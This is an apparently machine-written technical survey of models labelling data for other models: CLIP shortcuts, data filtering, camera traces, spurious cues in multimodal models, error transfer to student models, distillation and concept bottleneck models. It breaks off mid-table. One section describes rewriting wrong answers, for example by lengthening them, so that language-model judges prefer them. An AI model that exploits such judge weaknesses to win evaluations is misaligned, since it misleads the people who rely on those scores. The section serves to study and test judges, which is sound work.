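They also tested whether fuller class descriptions and prompt templates would help. The last column gives the change in AUC, the probability that a random picture of the class scores higher than a random misleading one.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Example | Change in AUC with better prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word | 76 | "Crane", a bird or a machine | +0.151 |
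| Compound noun | 78 | "Egyptian cat" | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | A printed word that resembles the class name | +0.117 |
| Accompanying cue | 57 | An object or setting that often appears with the class | −0.005 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the words in the label and are not strictly shortcuts. They do little harm in a narrow collection such as a bird dataset, which contains no construction cranes to confuse with the birds. They matter more when scoring a general collection such as ImageNet against thousands of short concept names.

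Better wording did not reduce the errors caused by accompanying cues. If CLIP associates landbirds with woodland, a fuller description of a landbird will probably match woodland too. The counts do not measure how common each kind of error is, because Dreyer and colleagues looked only at pictures that already had suspiciously high scores.

### Filtering web data by CLIP score

Text in images is a larger problem than 21 cases suggest, because projects such as LAION-2B use CLIP scores to choose the image-caption pairs that later models are trained on. Suppose a picture of a sign that reads "Savannah sparrow" has those same words as its caption. CLIP can match the letters to the caption, so the pair may score highly even though the picture contains no bird. A good photograph of the sparrow with the caption "seen on my walk this morning" may score poorly. The filter would then keep the sign and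 discard the photograph, leaving the next model with more training examples for reading text and fewer for recognising sparrows.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) proposed *T-MARS* to remove image-caption pairs that match mainly because of text in the image. They mask the text in each image, recalculate the CLIP score, and discard the pair if the new score is low. This discards a photograph of a sign whose caption repeats its words, but keeps a photograph of a sparrow with a small printed label in the corner.

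Masking text does not remove other cues. A landbird in a wood matches its caption very well, so a filter based on CLIP scores is unlikely to discard it. The audit by Sarridis and colleagues allows a rough comparison between models trained on CommonPool-1B, which they describe as unfiltered, and on DataComp-1B, which they describe as filtered by CLIP score. The models trained on filtered data averaged 77.3% on ImageNet, compared with 54.0% for those trained on unfiltered data. Their average worst-group accuracy was also higher on CelebA, at 81.1% compared with 52.7%, but on UrbanCars it was 62.0% for both sets of models. The two sets contain different models, so this is only weak evidence that filtering leaves combinations of cues in place.

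Other filters may do better. Sarridis and colleagues report an average of 78.7% on UrbanCars for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, and 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute the whole difference to curation. But DFNDR-2B comes from the developers of one model family, MobileCLIP2, so the design of those models may explain part of the difference.

### Traces of the camera

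Some cues are patterns too faint to see, which cameras, lenses and image compression leave in the pixels. These patterns correlate with the subject of a picture because people photograph different things in different ways. Stojnić and colleagues found that in LAION, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and that pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

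One experiment tested whether models learn from traces of JPEG compression by recompressing the ImageNet photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. Each class was assigned one combination, and the share of its pictures that received it varied, with random settings for the rest. As the link between class and settings grew stronger, the trained networks became better at identifying the settings. When the link was very strong, they also became worse at recognising ordinary pictures. When every picture had its class's settings, the networks' features barely separated two example classes but clearly separated different JPEG settings.

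Stojnić and colleagues also used CLIP's training objective to train models on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weak, natural or strong. They then gave each model a photograph from one type of camera, such as a phone, and had it find a photograph with a matching subject taken with another type. The wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query in one condition and from a different type in the other. A model that ignored the camera would do equally well in both. The strong link consistently widened the performance gap between the two conditions, and the weak link tended to narrow it.

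The size of the effect on real labels is unknown. On a scale from 0 to 1, the natural link between class and JPEG settings in ImageNet is only 0.047, so the effect on a typical project may be very small. The risk is higher when a collection combines sources. For example, if enthusiasts with long lenses supplied the photographs of rare sparrows and phone users supplied those of common ones, JPEG settings could become a cue to the species that nobody could find by looking at the photographs.

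### CLIP scores compared with trained classifiers

A small classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, like the one that separated cats from dogs, may rely more on accompanying cues than CLIP's own score for a concept name does. Dreyer and colleagues compared these scores with linear classifiers trained on the same vectors. The scores were better at separating pictures of the concept from pictures that contained only an accompanying cue, but the classifiers were better with ambiguous words and text in images.

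This is plausible, because a classifier can use any cue that works in its own training set, while CLIP learned the name from a much wider range of pictures. But the comparison may favour CLIP, because the test included 50 cues that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet, the dataset on which Dreyer and colleagues trained the classifiers.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma using vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin images. The classifier learned to treat a reddish background as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When they made the test images redder, its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. Experts had labelled the images, so correct labels alone did not prevent the shortcut.

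### Shortcuts in generative models

A generative model may answer that it is raining because a picture shows an umbrella, even though the sun is shining. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects errors of this kind. Yang and colleagues began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then attributed 1,717 of its errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

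They tested 15 models on the original images, the generated images with the cue, and ordinary questions from the same sources. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
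| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images. GPT-4o's result is expected because the benchmark consists of its own errors, but the other models' results suggest that the same cues lead different models to the same wrong answers. A second model used to check the first model's labels may therefore confirm a false label.

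The benchmark does not show that such errors are common. The 194 confirmed cases are only 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors, although GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed others. The definition is also broad enough to include mistaking a mannequin for a person, which is more a confusion between lookalikes than reliance on an accompanying cue.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, still close to guessing. Further training worked better. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the cues, its accuracy on original images with other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. They suggest that the model had been relying on shortcuts for part of its ordinary performance, which would also explain why pretraining preserves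 them.

### Length and wording in language-model judges

Language models also label text, for example by judging which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgements to evaluate and train models. Length is an obvious shortcut, because a judge that prefers longer answers is right whenever the better answer is also longer.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BIASSCOPE* by having a language model rewrite the wrong answer in each pair. The rewrite was meant to stay wrong but gain a particular feature, such as greater length. They then measured how often a judge preferred the rewrite to the right answer.

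| Version of the wrong answer | LLaMA judge, error rate | Mistral judge, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Lengthened | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Lengthened, then cut to about the original length | 24.6% | 29.9% |
| Rewritten with various other features | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten with other features, then cut | 27.9% | 36.1% |

Roughly doubling the length of the wrong answers made both judges do worse than guessing. The other features include novelty, where a judge overrates unusual information, and exact wording, where it rates an answer that repeats the source text above an equally correct one. Lai and colleagues conclude that these features mislead judges independently of length, but their results support only a small independent effect. After they cut the rewritten answers to about the original length, the error rates were 3.0 and 1.4 points above the starting values,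 compared with 21.5 and 20.0 points before the cut. Cutting also removes whatever the rewriting added at the end, so the test cannot fully separate length from content.

BiasScope searches for such features automatically, and found 29 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 48 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. These counts are probably too high, because the method accepts any feature that raises the judge's error rate, however slightly, without checking whether the rise could be due to chance. Across seven judges, the accepted features raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 points on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct choices.

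Rewritten answers can mislead stronger models too. Lai and colleagues built a test, JudgeBench-Pro, from 1,178 rewritten pairs that Qwen3-32B had misjudged whichever answer came first. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 74.7% of them and Doubao-Seed-1.6 in 20.4%. Because every pair had already misled one judge, these figures don't estimate how often the two models misjudge ordinary text. The difference between them shows that a rewrite that misleads one strong judge may not mislead another, whereas the images in SpuriVerse misled every model that Yang and colleagues tried.

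## Does the second model copy the errors?

A student model does not always repeat its annotator's mistakes. What it learns depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which examples are mislabeled, and a short calculation for two classes shows why.

Suppose the student has to decide whether a sparrow's chest is striped (label 1) or plain (label 0). Let p be the true chance of a striped chest given what a photograph shows. It is close to 0 or 1 for a clear photograph and might be 0.7 for a blurred one. The annotator flips each label with the same probability e. A label of 1 is either a true 1 that the annotator left alone or a 0 that it flipped, so the chance of observing label 1 is

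q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The best classifier answers "striped" whenever the probability of that label is above one half. If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is. A student that learns q perfectly therefore gives the same answers as one that learned p from perfect labels.

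The student still needs more labels when they are noisy, because the factor 1 − 2e brings q closer to one half. In the earlier crow example, e was 0.2 and the majority of 25 labels was almost always right. With e = 0.4, that majority would be wrong about 15% of the time, and the student would need roughly 270 labels to be as reliable as before.

Most of a concept's positive labels can be false without changing the best classifier. In the earlier example of a rare concept, 73% of the positive labels were false. If those mistakes are random and the photographs are clear, the chance of a positive label is 0.9 where the concept is present and 0.05 where it is absent. The first is above one half and the second is below it, so a student with enough data could learn the concept perfectly.

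Unequal error rates do shift the decision. If the annotator invents label 1 with probability f and misses it with probability m, then q = f + (1 − f − m)p. As long as f is below one half and f + m is below 1, the student answers 1 only when

p > (½ − f) / (1 − f − m)

An annotator that produces no false positives but misses 40% of the true cases raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.83. The student would then answer 0 for a case whose true chance of being positive is 0.7, so frequent misses make the student answer 1 too rarely.

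### When more data teaches the error

The equation for symmetric flips also holds when e varies between photographs. The student learns the right answer for photographs where e is below one half and the wrong answer for those where e is above one half.

The annotator that classified birds by their background mislabeled only 5% of the photographs, but its error rate e was 0 on usual backgrounds and 1 on unusual ones. Training the student on more photographs labeled this way would make it more confident that a duck in the woods is a landbird.

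This reasoning assumes that:

- the annotator's mistakes on different photographs are independent once their content is taken into account;
- the student is flexible enough to represent the best classifier, and has enough data of every kind to find it;
- the student will later work on the same kinds of photographs.

With little data, a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels, which the calculation ignores.

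The value of e also depends on the student's input. If the student receives only the bird, cut out of its background, it can't distinguish a duck photographed in a wood from one photographed on a lake, so the annotator's mistakes act like random flips of 5% of the labels. The student would then learn to classify the birds correctly and do better than its annotator. A student that also receives the background but tends to rely on other features might improve on its annotator too, though less reliably.

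### Names that both models miss

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) examines how labelling errors pass to a student model in named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and classifying each as a type, such as person, organisation or disease. Two open language models, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen3 model, labelled the training texts of four datasets. The researchers then trained much smaller models on these labels and tested them against human labels.

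The table shows results for the larger student, XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the best set of generated labels for each dataset. The scores are F1, which combines the share of reported names that are right with the share of true names found. A perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | Annotator | Student, annotator's labels | Student, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes (18 types of name) | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
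| NoiseBench (4 types) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (4 types) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The student scored within about three points of its annotator every time. Human labels would have raised its score by 9 to 17 points, so the generated labels were limiting its performance.

Two models can get similar scores but make different mistakes. To check whether the student's mistakes matched the annotator's, Merdjanovska and colleagues also had the annotator label the test texts, which the student had never seen, and counted how many of the student's errors occurred where the annotator had also made an error.

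| Student's error | Annotator also wrong there | Annotator right there |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a name | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Right type, partly wrong boundary | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Reported a name that wasn't there | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| Wrong type | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Because these texts were new to the student, it can't have memorised the annotator's labels for them. The overlap must come from tendencies the two models share.

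The student may not have learned all of those habits from the annotator. Some sentences are hard for any model, and a student trained on human labels would probably miss some of the same names. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't report results for such a student, so 79% is not the share of misses that the labels caused. The same problem affects the differences between the rows. Missed names might overlap more only because obscure names are hard for any model. But copying is still plausible, because an annotator that often leaves names out raises the student's threshold for reporting one.

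The percentages are also shares of the student's errors, not the annotator's. A student that corrected nine in ten of the annotator's misses could still show a 79% overlap if it added few misses of its own. That is unlikely here because the F1 scores are similar.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the wrong labels lower the student's score. On NoiseBench, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the human labels to find every wrong label and excluded those words from the training objective, leaving the texts and the remaining labels unchanged. The smaller student, DistilBERT, then scored almost as well as it did when trained only on human labels, so the wrong labels must have caused most of the drop in its score.

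### Leaving doubtful labels out of training

In a real project, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried to identify them during training by comparing each label with the student's current prediction. Words on which the two agree are always used for training, while words on which they disagree are used only if the student's confidence in its prediction is above a threshold. This rule, as given in the paper's formulas, is surprising because a confident disagreement seems to be a better sign of a wrong label than an unconfident one.

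The method sets the threshold by fitting two overlapping curves to the confidence values in the training data. It treats one curve as the distribution for correct labels and the other as the distribution for wrong labels, and puts the threshold where both are equally likely. It updates the threshold three times during training.

Their main idea is to handle different kinds of error separately. One version examines only words that the annotator left unmarked but the student labels as names, which are possible misses. Another examines only words that the annotator marked as names but the student labels differently. The best version for each dataset raised DistilBERT's average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points and XLM-RoBERTa's by 1.2 to 1.6. The largest single gain was 4.6 points, on a set of Wikigold labels in which 64% of the annotator's errors were invented names.

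These figures use whichever version did best on the test, so a project that has to choose a version in advance should expect smaller gains. The version for possible missed names, which Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend as the default, raised scores by an average of 0.65 points with DistilBERT and 0.9 with XLM-RoBERTa. It slightly lowered both students' scores on NoiseBench, where missed names were never the most common error by a clear margin and were usually outnumbered by wrong types or invented names.

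Removing too many labels does more harm than leaving the errors in. When one threshold covered all kinds of disagreement, DistilBERT's average on BC5CDR fell from 69.6 to 64.4. Using both specialised versions together also did badly, because it removed more than twice as many words as the two did separately.

Choosing a version requires some knowledge of the annotator's errors, which can change with the prompt. On NoiseBench, gpt-oss-120b's errors were mostly wrong types with one prompt, while its most common error with a simpler prompt was invented names. Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the mix of errors requires a small set of correct labels, although the method is designed to train without any.

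### Can a student outdo its annotator?

The NoiseBench student scored 0.9 points higher than its annotator, and larger improvements are possible when the student is the stronger model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues reported that a strong pretrained model trained on a weaker model's labels often outperforms the weaker one. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation and studied it as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves.

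Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examined whether the result holds when the data contain a misleading cue. Their mathematical model has a majority group, in which the cue agrees with the right answer, and a minority group, in which it doesn't. The minority group's share matters in three places: the annotator's own training data (ℓ), the examples the annotator labels for the student (u), and the test data (t).

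The formula is simplest when the two models represent the cue in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labelled examples. The expected errors are then proportional to

annotator: k + (t − ℓ)² D

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² D

Here D measures how far apart the two groups are in the annotator's features, compared with the variation within each group. The number k is at least 2 and grows with the number of cue features that the annotator mixes with the relevant ones. The student does better when its error is smaller, which means

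((u − ℓ)² − (t − ℓ)²) D < k − 1

If the minority has the same share in both sets of training data, then u = ℓ and the left side can't be positive, so the student always does better than the annotator. But if the annotator was trained on data with a 40% minority and labels examples with a 10% minority, and both models are tested on balanced data, the left side is 0.08 D. With k = 2, the student does worse than the annotator whenever D is above 12.5, however many examples the annotator labels.

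The formula also predicts that when an annotator learned from data with few exceptions, balancing its new examples can increase the student's error. Suppose ℓ is 0.05 and the test is balanced. If the new examples also have a 5% minority, the student avoids the whole error term that involves D. If they are balanced, the student's term is as large as the annotator's, and only the advantage of k − 1 remains. One explanation is that the annotator makes more mistakes on the minority, so a balanced collection contains more wrong labels.

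The student usually gains less when it and its annotator represent the cue in similar ways. This is a reason to choose a student that differs from the annotator in more than size.

The theory assumes that both models can represent the right answer and that the annotator's errors come entirely from noise in a limited training set, so unlimited data would make the annotator perfect. It leaves out an important kind of annotator, one whose errors persist despite abundant data. CLIP still relied on backgrounds after training on hundreds of millions of images, so the formulas don't show that a student would overcome a shortcut of that kind.

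### Ten pairs of image models

Liu and colleagues tested the predictions with ten pairs drawn from five pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINOv2. They left the image encoders unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. The weaker model in each pair supplied the labels.

They used three datasets besides Waterbirds. BFFHQ contains faces in which age and gender usually go together. In ImageNet-9, the background predicts the object. BG-COCO, which they created, shows cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. Minority images made up 5% of the original training data in Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% in BFFHQ, and 0% in ImageNet-9.

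When the annotator had learned from balanced data, the student's advantage in average accuracy usually grew if the minority group made up a larger share of the examples the annotator labelled. It grew in all ten pairs on Waterbirds and BFFHQ, nine on BG-COCO and seven on ImageNet-9.

When the annotator had learned from the original unbalanced data and the new examples were equally unbalanced, the students still did better than the annotator on average on all four datasets. Balancing the new examples reduced this advantage in seven of the ten pairs on Waterbirds, eight each on BFFHQ and BG-COCO, and nine on ImageNet-9. The annotator and the test stayed the same, so a smaller advantage means a less accurate student. Adding images of ducks in woods can therefore make the student less accurate if a biased annotator labels them.

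The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it was most confident after the first round. They also replace the usual penalty for giving the recorded label a low probability. If the student gives that label a probability of r, the usual penalty is −ln r, which has no upper limit. The replacement, generalised cross-entropy, is

(1 − r^c) / c

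where c is a setting between 0 and 1. With r = 0.01, the usual penalty is 4.6, while the replacement with c = 0.7 is about 1.4. A label that the student considers very unlikely, perhaps because it is wrong, thus has less influence on training.

The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting. On Waterbirds, average accuracy improved by a mean of 7.0% and worst-group accuracy by a mean of 21.1%. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 60% accuracy would count as 20%.

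With a biased annotator and balanced examples, the examples that the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority, and nearly all of them had correct labels. The second round therefore helps the minority by discarding most minority examples. This agrees with the experiment on names, in which having no label was better than having a wrong one. Selecting the examples mattered more than the new penalty in this setting. Using all the examples lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.6 points, while going back to the usual penalty lowered it by 2.4.

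The method doesn't require recording which group each example belongs to, but where Liu and colleagues needed validation data, they took it from a balanced set with correct labels. Without such a set, it would be harder to choose how many examples to keep.

### Shortcuts learned from correct labels

A student can also learn a shortcut that its annotator doesn't use. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) showed this with distillation, in which a student learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities instead of single labels. The task was to distinguish five kinds of wading bird in ImageNet images, such as flamingos and spoonbills.

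Chormai and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some or all of the photographs. In training, each digit matched a species, so every altered flamingo photograph had a 1, but in the test the digits were random. The annotator had learned from ordinary photographs and mostly ignored the digits, so its labels remained accurate.

The simplest method trains the student to match only the annotator's outputs. SubDistill, a newer method, also matches the student's internal activations to the annotator's at four layers, using only the part of the annotator's activations that matters most for the five birds. The table gives test accuracy, and guessing would score 20%.

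| Annotator and student | Photographs with digits | Annotator | Student, outputs only | Student, SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, smaller ResNet18 | 0% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| | 50% | 97.6% | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| | 100% | 97.2% | 45.6% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet101, MobileNetV4 | 0% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 96.8% |
| | 50% | 98.0% | 62.7% | 92.7% |
| | 100% | 98.4% | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 96.4% |
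| | 50% | 99.6% | 72.7% | 92.1% |
| | 100% | 99.6% | 24.0% | 58.3% |

In terms of the earlier calculation, e is close to zero in every row, so an audit of the labels would find almost nothing wrong. But the training photographs differ from those in the test. When every photograph has a digit, the student can reproduce the annotator's answers as well by reading the digit as by recognising the bird, so training on correct labels does not favour recognising the bird.

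Training the student to reproduce the annotator's internal activations can lead it to use the bird. Those activations probably differ between two photographs of flamingos in ways that depend on the birds and not on the digit, so a student that uses only the digit can't reproduce them. Chormai and colleagues covered parts of the test images to see which parts affected the predictions. When every training photograph had a digit, the student trained on outputs alone relied mainly on the corner, while the SubDistill student relied mainly on the bird.

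Matching internal layers is not enough by itself. Three other methods that do this scored between 24% and 31% with the two larger annotators when every photograph had a digit, so SubDistill's advantage must come from how it chooses and compares the activations. The result is less certain because Chormai and colleagues helped to develop SubDistill, and because they chose the settings for every method on validation photographs with random digits. A project that doesn't know about the cue couldn't prepare such photographs.

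SubDistill also needs the annotator's internal activations, which commercial models usually don't provide and a file of finished labels doesn't contain. Even with those activations, if the annotator relied on the digit, matching them would probably teach the student to rely on it too.

### Guidance from a language model

A separate language model can also be used to constrain the student during training. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of this with image classifiers in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. The classifiers were trained on the datasets' own labels, and the language model did not label any images.

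In the explicit version, a frozen language model turns a written description of each class into a vector, and training adds a penalty when the similarities between images differ from the similarities between the descriptions of their classes. The implicit version inserts a frozen part of a language model between the image encoder and the classifier, with small trained layers to convert the vectors, and uses no descriptions.

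Gowda and colleagues tested both versions on Waterbirds and on a set of CelebA portraits in which hair colour was a misleading cue to gender. The table shows accuracy on the groups where the cue conflicts with the right answer.

| Group | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Women who aren't blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
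| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Accuracy rose in all four groups, but the shortcuts remained strong, and both bird groups stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. On a copy of CIFAR-10 in which each of the ten classes has a different colour tint, the better version raised accuracy only from 16.5% to 18.5%.

Checks by Gowda and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the descriptions explains only part of the gains from explicit guidance, although they attribute the gains to it. On CelebA, the correct descriptions raised overall accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%. Deliberately mismatched descriptions raised it to 68.9%, producing about 70% of that gain, and a language model with random weights produced more than half of the gain.

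The method's formula gives a reason to expect this. With two classes, the descriptions affect training only through the similarity between their two vectors. If mismatching the descriptions means swapping them, that similarity doesn't change. The rest of the penalty pulls images with the same label together. With many classes, the descriptions supply a separate similarity for every pair of classes, so their meaning could matter more.

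In a test of implicit guidance, Gowda and colleagues shuffled the weights within the language model's layers, which should destroy most of what it had learned about language. About two thirds of the gain on CelebA remained. A block with random weights did not help, so the size or distribution of the trained weights may be useful in itself.

These experiments show that an extra constraint can weaken a shortcut in the images when the labels are correct. They don't test whether it helps when the labels come from a biased annotator. Explicit guidance might even strengthen those errors, because the recorded label determines which description it uses. If an annotator labels a duck in a wood as a landbird, the penalty pulls its image towards the landbirds.

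## Are concepts supplied by models as good as experts' concepts?

When people have already labelled a dataset's concepts, researchers can check an annotator model's labels against the human ones, and then check the concepts a student model learns from the annotator's labels. Debole and colleagues did both on three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*

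| Dataset | Training images | Concepts | Answer to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, computer-drawn scenes with one object | 48,000 | 42 colours, sizes and shapes | Whether the object is a red pill |
| CelebA, celebrity portraits | 25,000 | 39 attributes, such as "wearing hat" | The person's gender |
| CUB, photographs of birds | 4,800 | 112 attributes, such as "striped breast" | One of 200 species |

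They trained five concept bottleneck models on each. A standard CBM learned its concepts from the human labels. Label-free CBM and LaBo used CLIP's scores, and VLG-CBM used labels from the detector Grounding DINO. The fifth, a simple baseline, learned from the yes/no answers of LLaVA-Phi3, a small generative model.

Every model had to use the dataset's own list of concepts. This ruled out mistakes in proposing concepts, such as "a trackpad or mouse", which appears in VLG-CBM's original list for birds. It also meant switching off the filters that Label-free CBM normally uses to drop badly learned concepts, which put that model at a slight disadvantage compared with ordinary use.

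Debole and colleagues treat the human labels as correct. This is safe for Shapes3D, where the program that drew each scene also recorded its contents. It is less safe for CelebA, because people disagree about attributes such as "attractive", "big nose" and "young". Some of the differences between the model's labels and the human labels on CelebA may therefore not be errors by the model.

### How well do the annotators agree with people?

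The table compares the annotators' labels with human labels. Precision is the share of an annotator's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true labels the annotator finds.

| Annotator | Shapes3D, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | CUB, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
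| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These are macro averages, which normally give "present" and "absent" equal weight. If these do, random answers would have a recall of 0.5, so CLIP on CUB and Grounding DINO on CelebA do only slightly better than guessing. The Shapes3D figures must be averaged differently, because under the usual rule an annotator that always answered "absent" would already reach 0.5. On Shapes3D, Debole and colleagues took CLIP's highest-scoring option in each group, such as one wall colour out of ten. Choosing at random within each group would give about 0.12 for both precision and recall, so CLIP does better than guessing on Shapes3D and LLaVA barely does.

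Debole and colleagues also used human labels from part of the test set to fit CLIP's threshold for each concept, which an ordinary project can't do. Without those labels, CLIP would probably have done worse.

The low scores on Shapes3D are surprising, because the training data of all three annotators must have included plenty of colours and simple shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that the artificial look of the pictures is the cause. CLIP's difficulty matching colours to objects may also contribute, since each scene has a coloured floor, wall and object. In Label-free CBM, which learned from CLIP, the unit for "green object" also carried information about green and lime floors and walls, so CLIP seems to detect the colour without linking it to a particular object.

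### Did the annotators already know the species?

Grounding DINO's scores on CUB are suspiciously high, since there is no obvious reason why a detector would do so much better with the colour of a bird's nape than with eyeglasses and hats.

A possible explanation is that VLG-CBM prompts the detector only with the concepts listed for each image's class, and CUB's cleaned labels don't vary within a species. If Debole and colleagues kept this procedure and built each species' list from those labels, the detector was prompted only with concepts that the human labels marked as present, so it could not report any that they marked as absent.

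The scores themselves fit this suspicion. Suppose that 22% of the concepts apply to a typical bird, and that an annotator finds 80% of these and never reports an absent one. Its recall is 0.80 for "present" and 1 for "absent", which averages 0.90. Its precision is 1 for "present" and, for "absent",

0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.20) = 0.95

which averages 0.97. Those are Grounding DINO's scores. If the annotator finds only 32% of the present concepts, the same calculation gives a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.92, which are LLaVA's scores. Both sets of labels therefore look as if they contain almost no false positives, which is hard to believe of a small generative model answering freely about 112 features of a bird.

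The same procedure would help little on the other two datasets. They have only two classes, and nearly every concept occurs in both, so a list for each class would leave out almost nothing. Agreement is indeed much lower there. Debole and colleagues don't state which concepts they put in the detector's prompt, so this explanation is an inference. Until that is known, 0.97 and 0.90 are poor evidence that Grounding DINO can label birds whose species is unknown.

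### Four measures of a learned concept

Agreement with human labels describes the annotator. For the students, Debole and colleagues used four measures.

Concept AUC measures accuracy by how well the scores rank images with a concept above images without it. It is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over all concepts.

Leakage measures how much the concept scores reveal about the final answer beyond what the true concepts reveal. The calculation has four steps:

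1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the answer, weakest first.
2. Train two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first ℓ concepts, one using the human labels and one using the student's scores. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's.
3. Repeat this for every ℓ from one concept to all of them, count any negative difference as zero, and take the average.
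4. Divide by the largest value this average could have, which is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers that used human labels.

Suppose there are three concepts, and the classifiers reach an F1 of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 with human labels and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75 with the student's scores. The differences are 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05, so the average after step 3 is 0.117. The average F1 with human labels is 0.633, so the leakage is 0.117 / (1 − 0.633), or 0.32. The concepts with the lowest F1 with human labels contribute most to the leakage. "Wearing hat" should be a poor predictor of a person's gender, so if its score predicts gender well, the score must contain information about something other than hats.

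Disentanglement measures whether each learned concept is about one thing. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicts the human labels from the student's scores. For learned concept i, let P_ij be the share of its total importance that goes to predicting true concept j. With k concepts, its score is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij

This score is 1 if the learned concept helps to predict only one true concept, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is a weighted average across learned concepts. The score falls slowly as a learned concept spreads over more true concepts. With 112 true concepts, a learned concept that helps equally with two of them and with no others still scores 0.85. A score of 0.28 on Shapes3D corresponds to a learned concept spread evenly over about 15 of the 42 true concepts.

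Impurity allows for real relationships between concepts. For example, bald people don't have bangs, so a good "bald" unit should help predict "bangs". The measure compares the table of importances for the student's scores with the table obtained by predicting the human labels from one another. A value of 0 means the tables match, and 1 is the worst possible result.

### Accurate answers, inaccurate concepts

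The results below are averages over five training runs. Answer F1 measures how well each model predicts the final answer. Higher is better for answer F1, concept AUC and disentanglement, and lower is better for leakage and impurity.

| Dataset and model | Answer F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3D** | | | | | |
| Standard CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
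| LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| **CelebA** | | | | | |
| Standard CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
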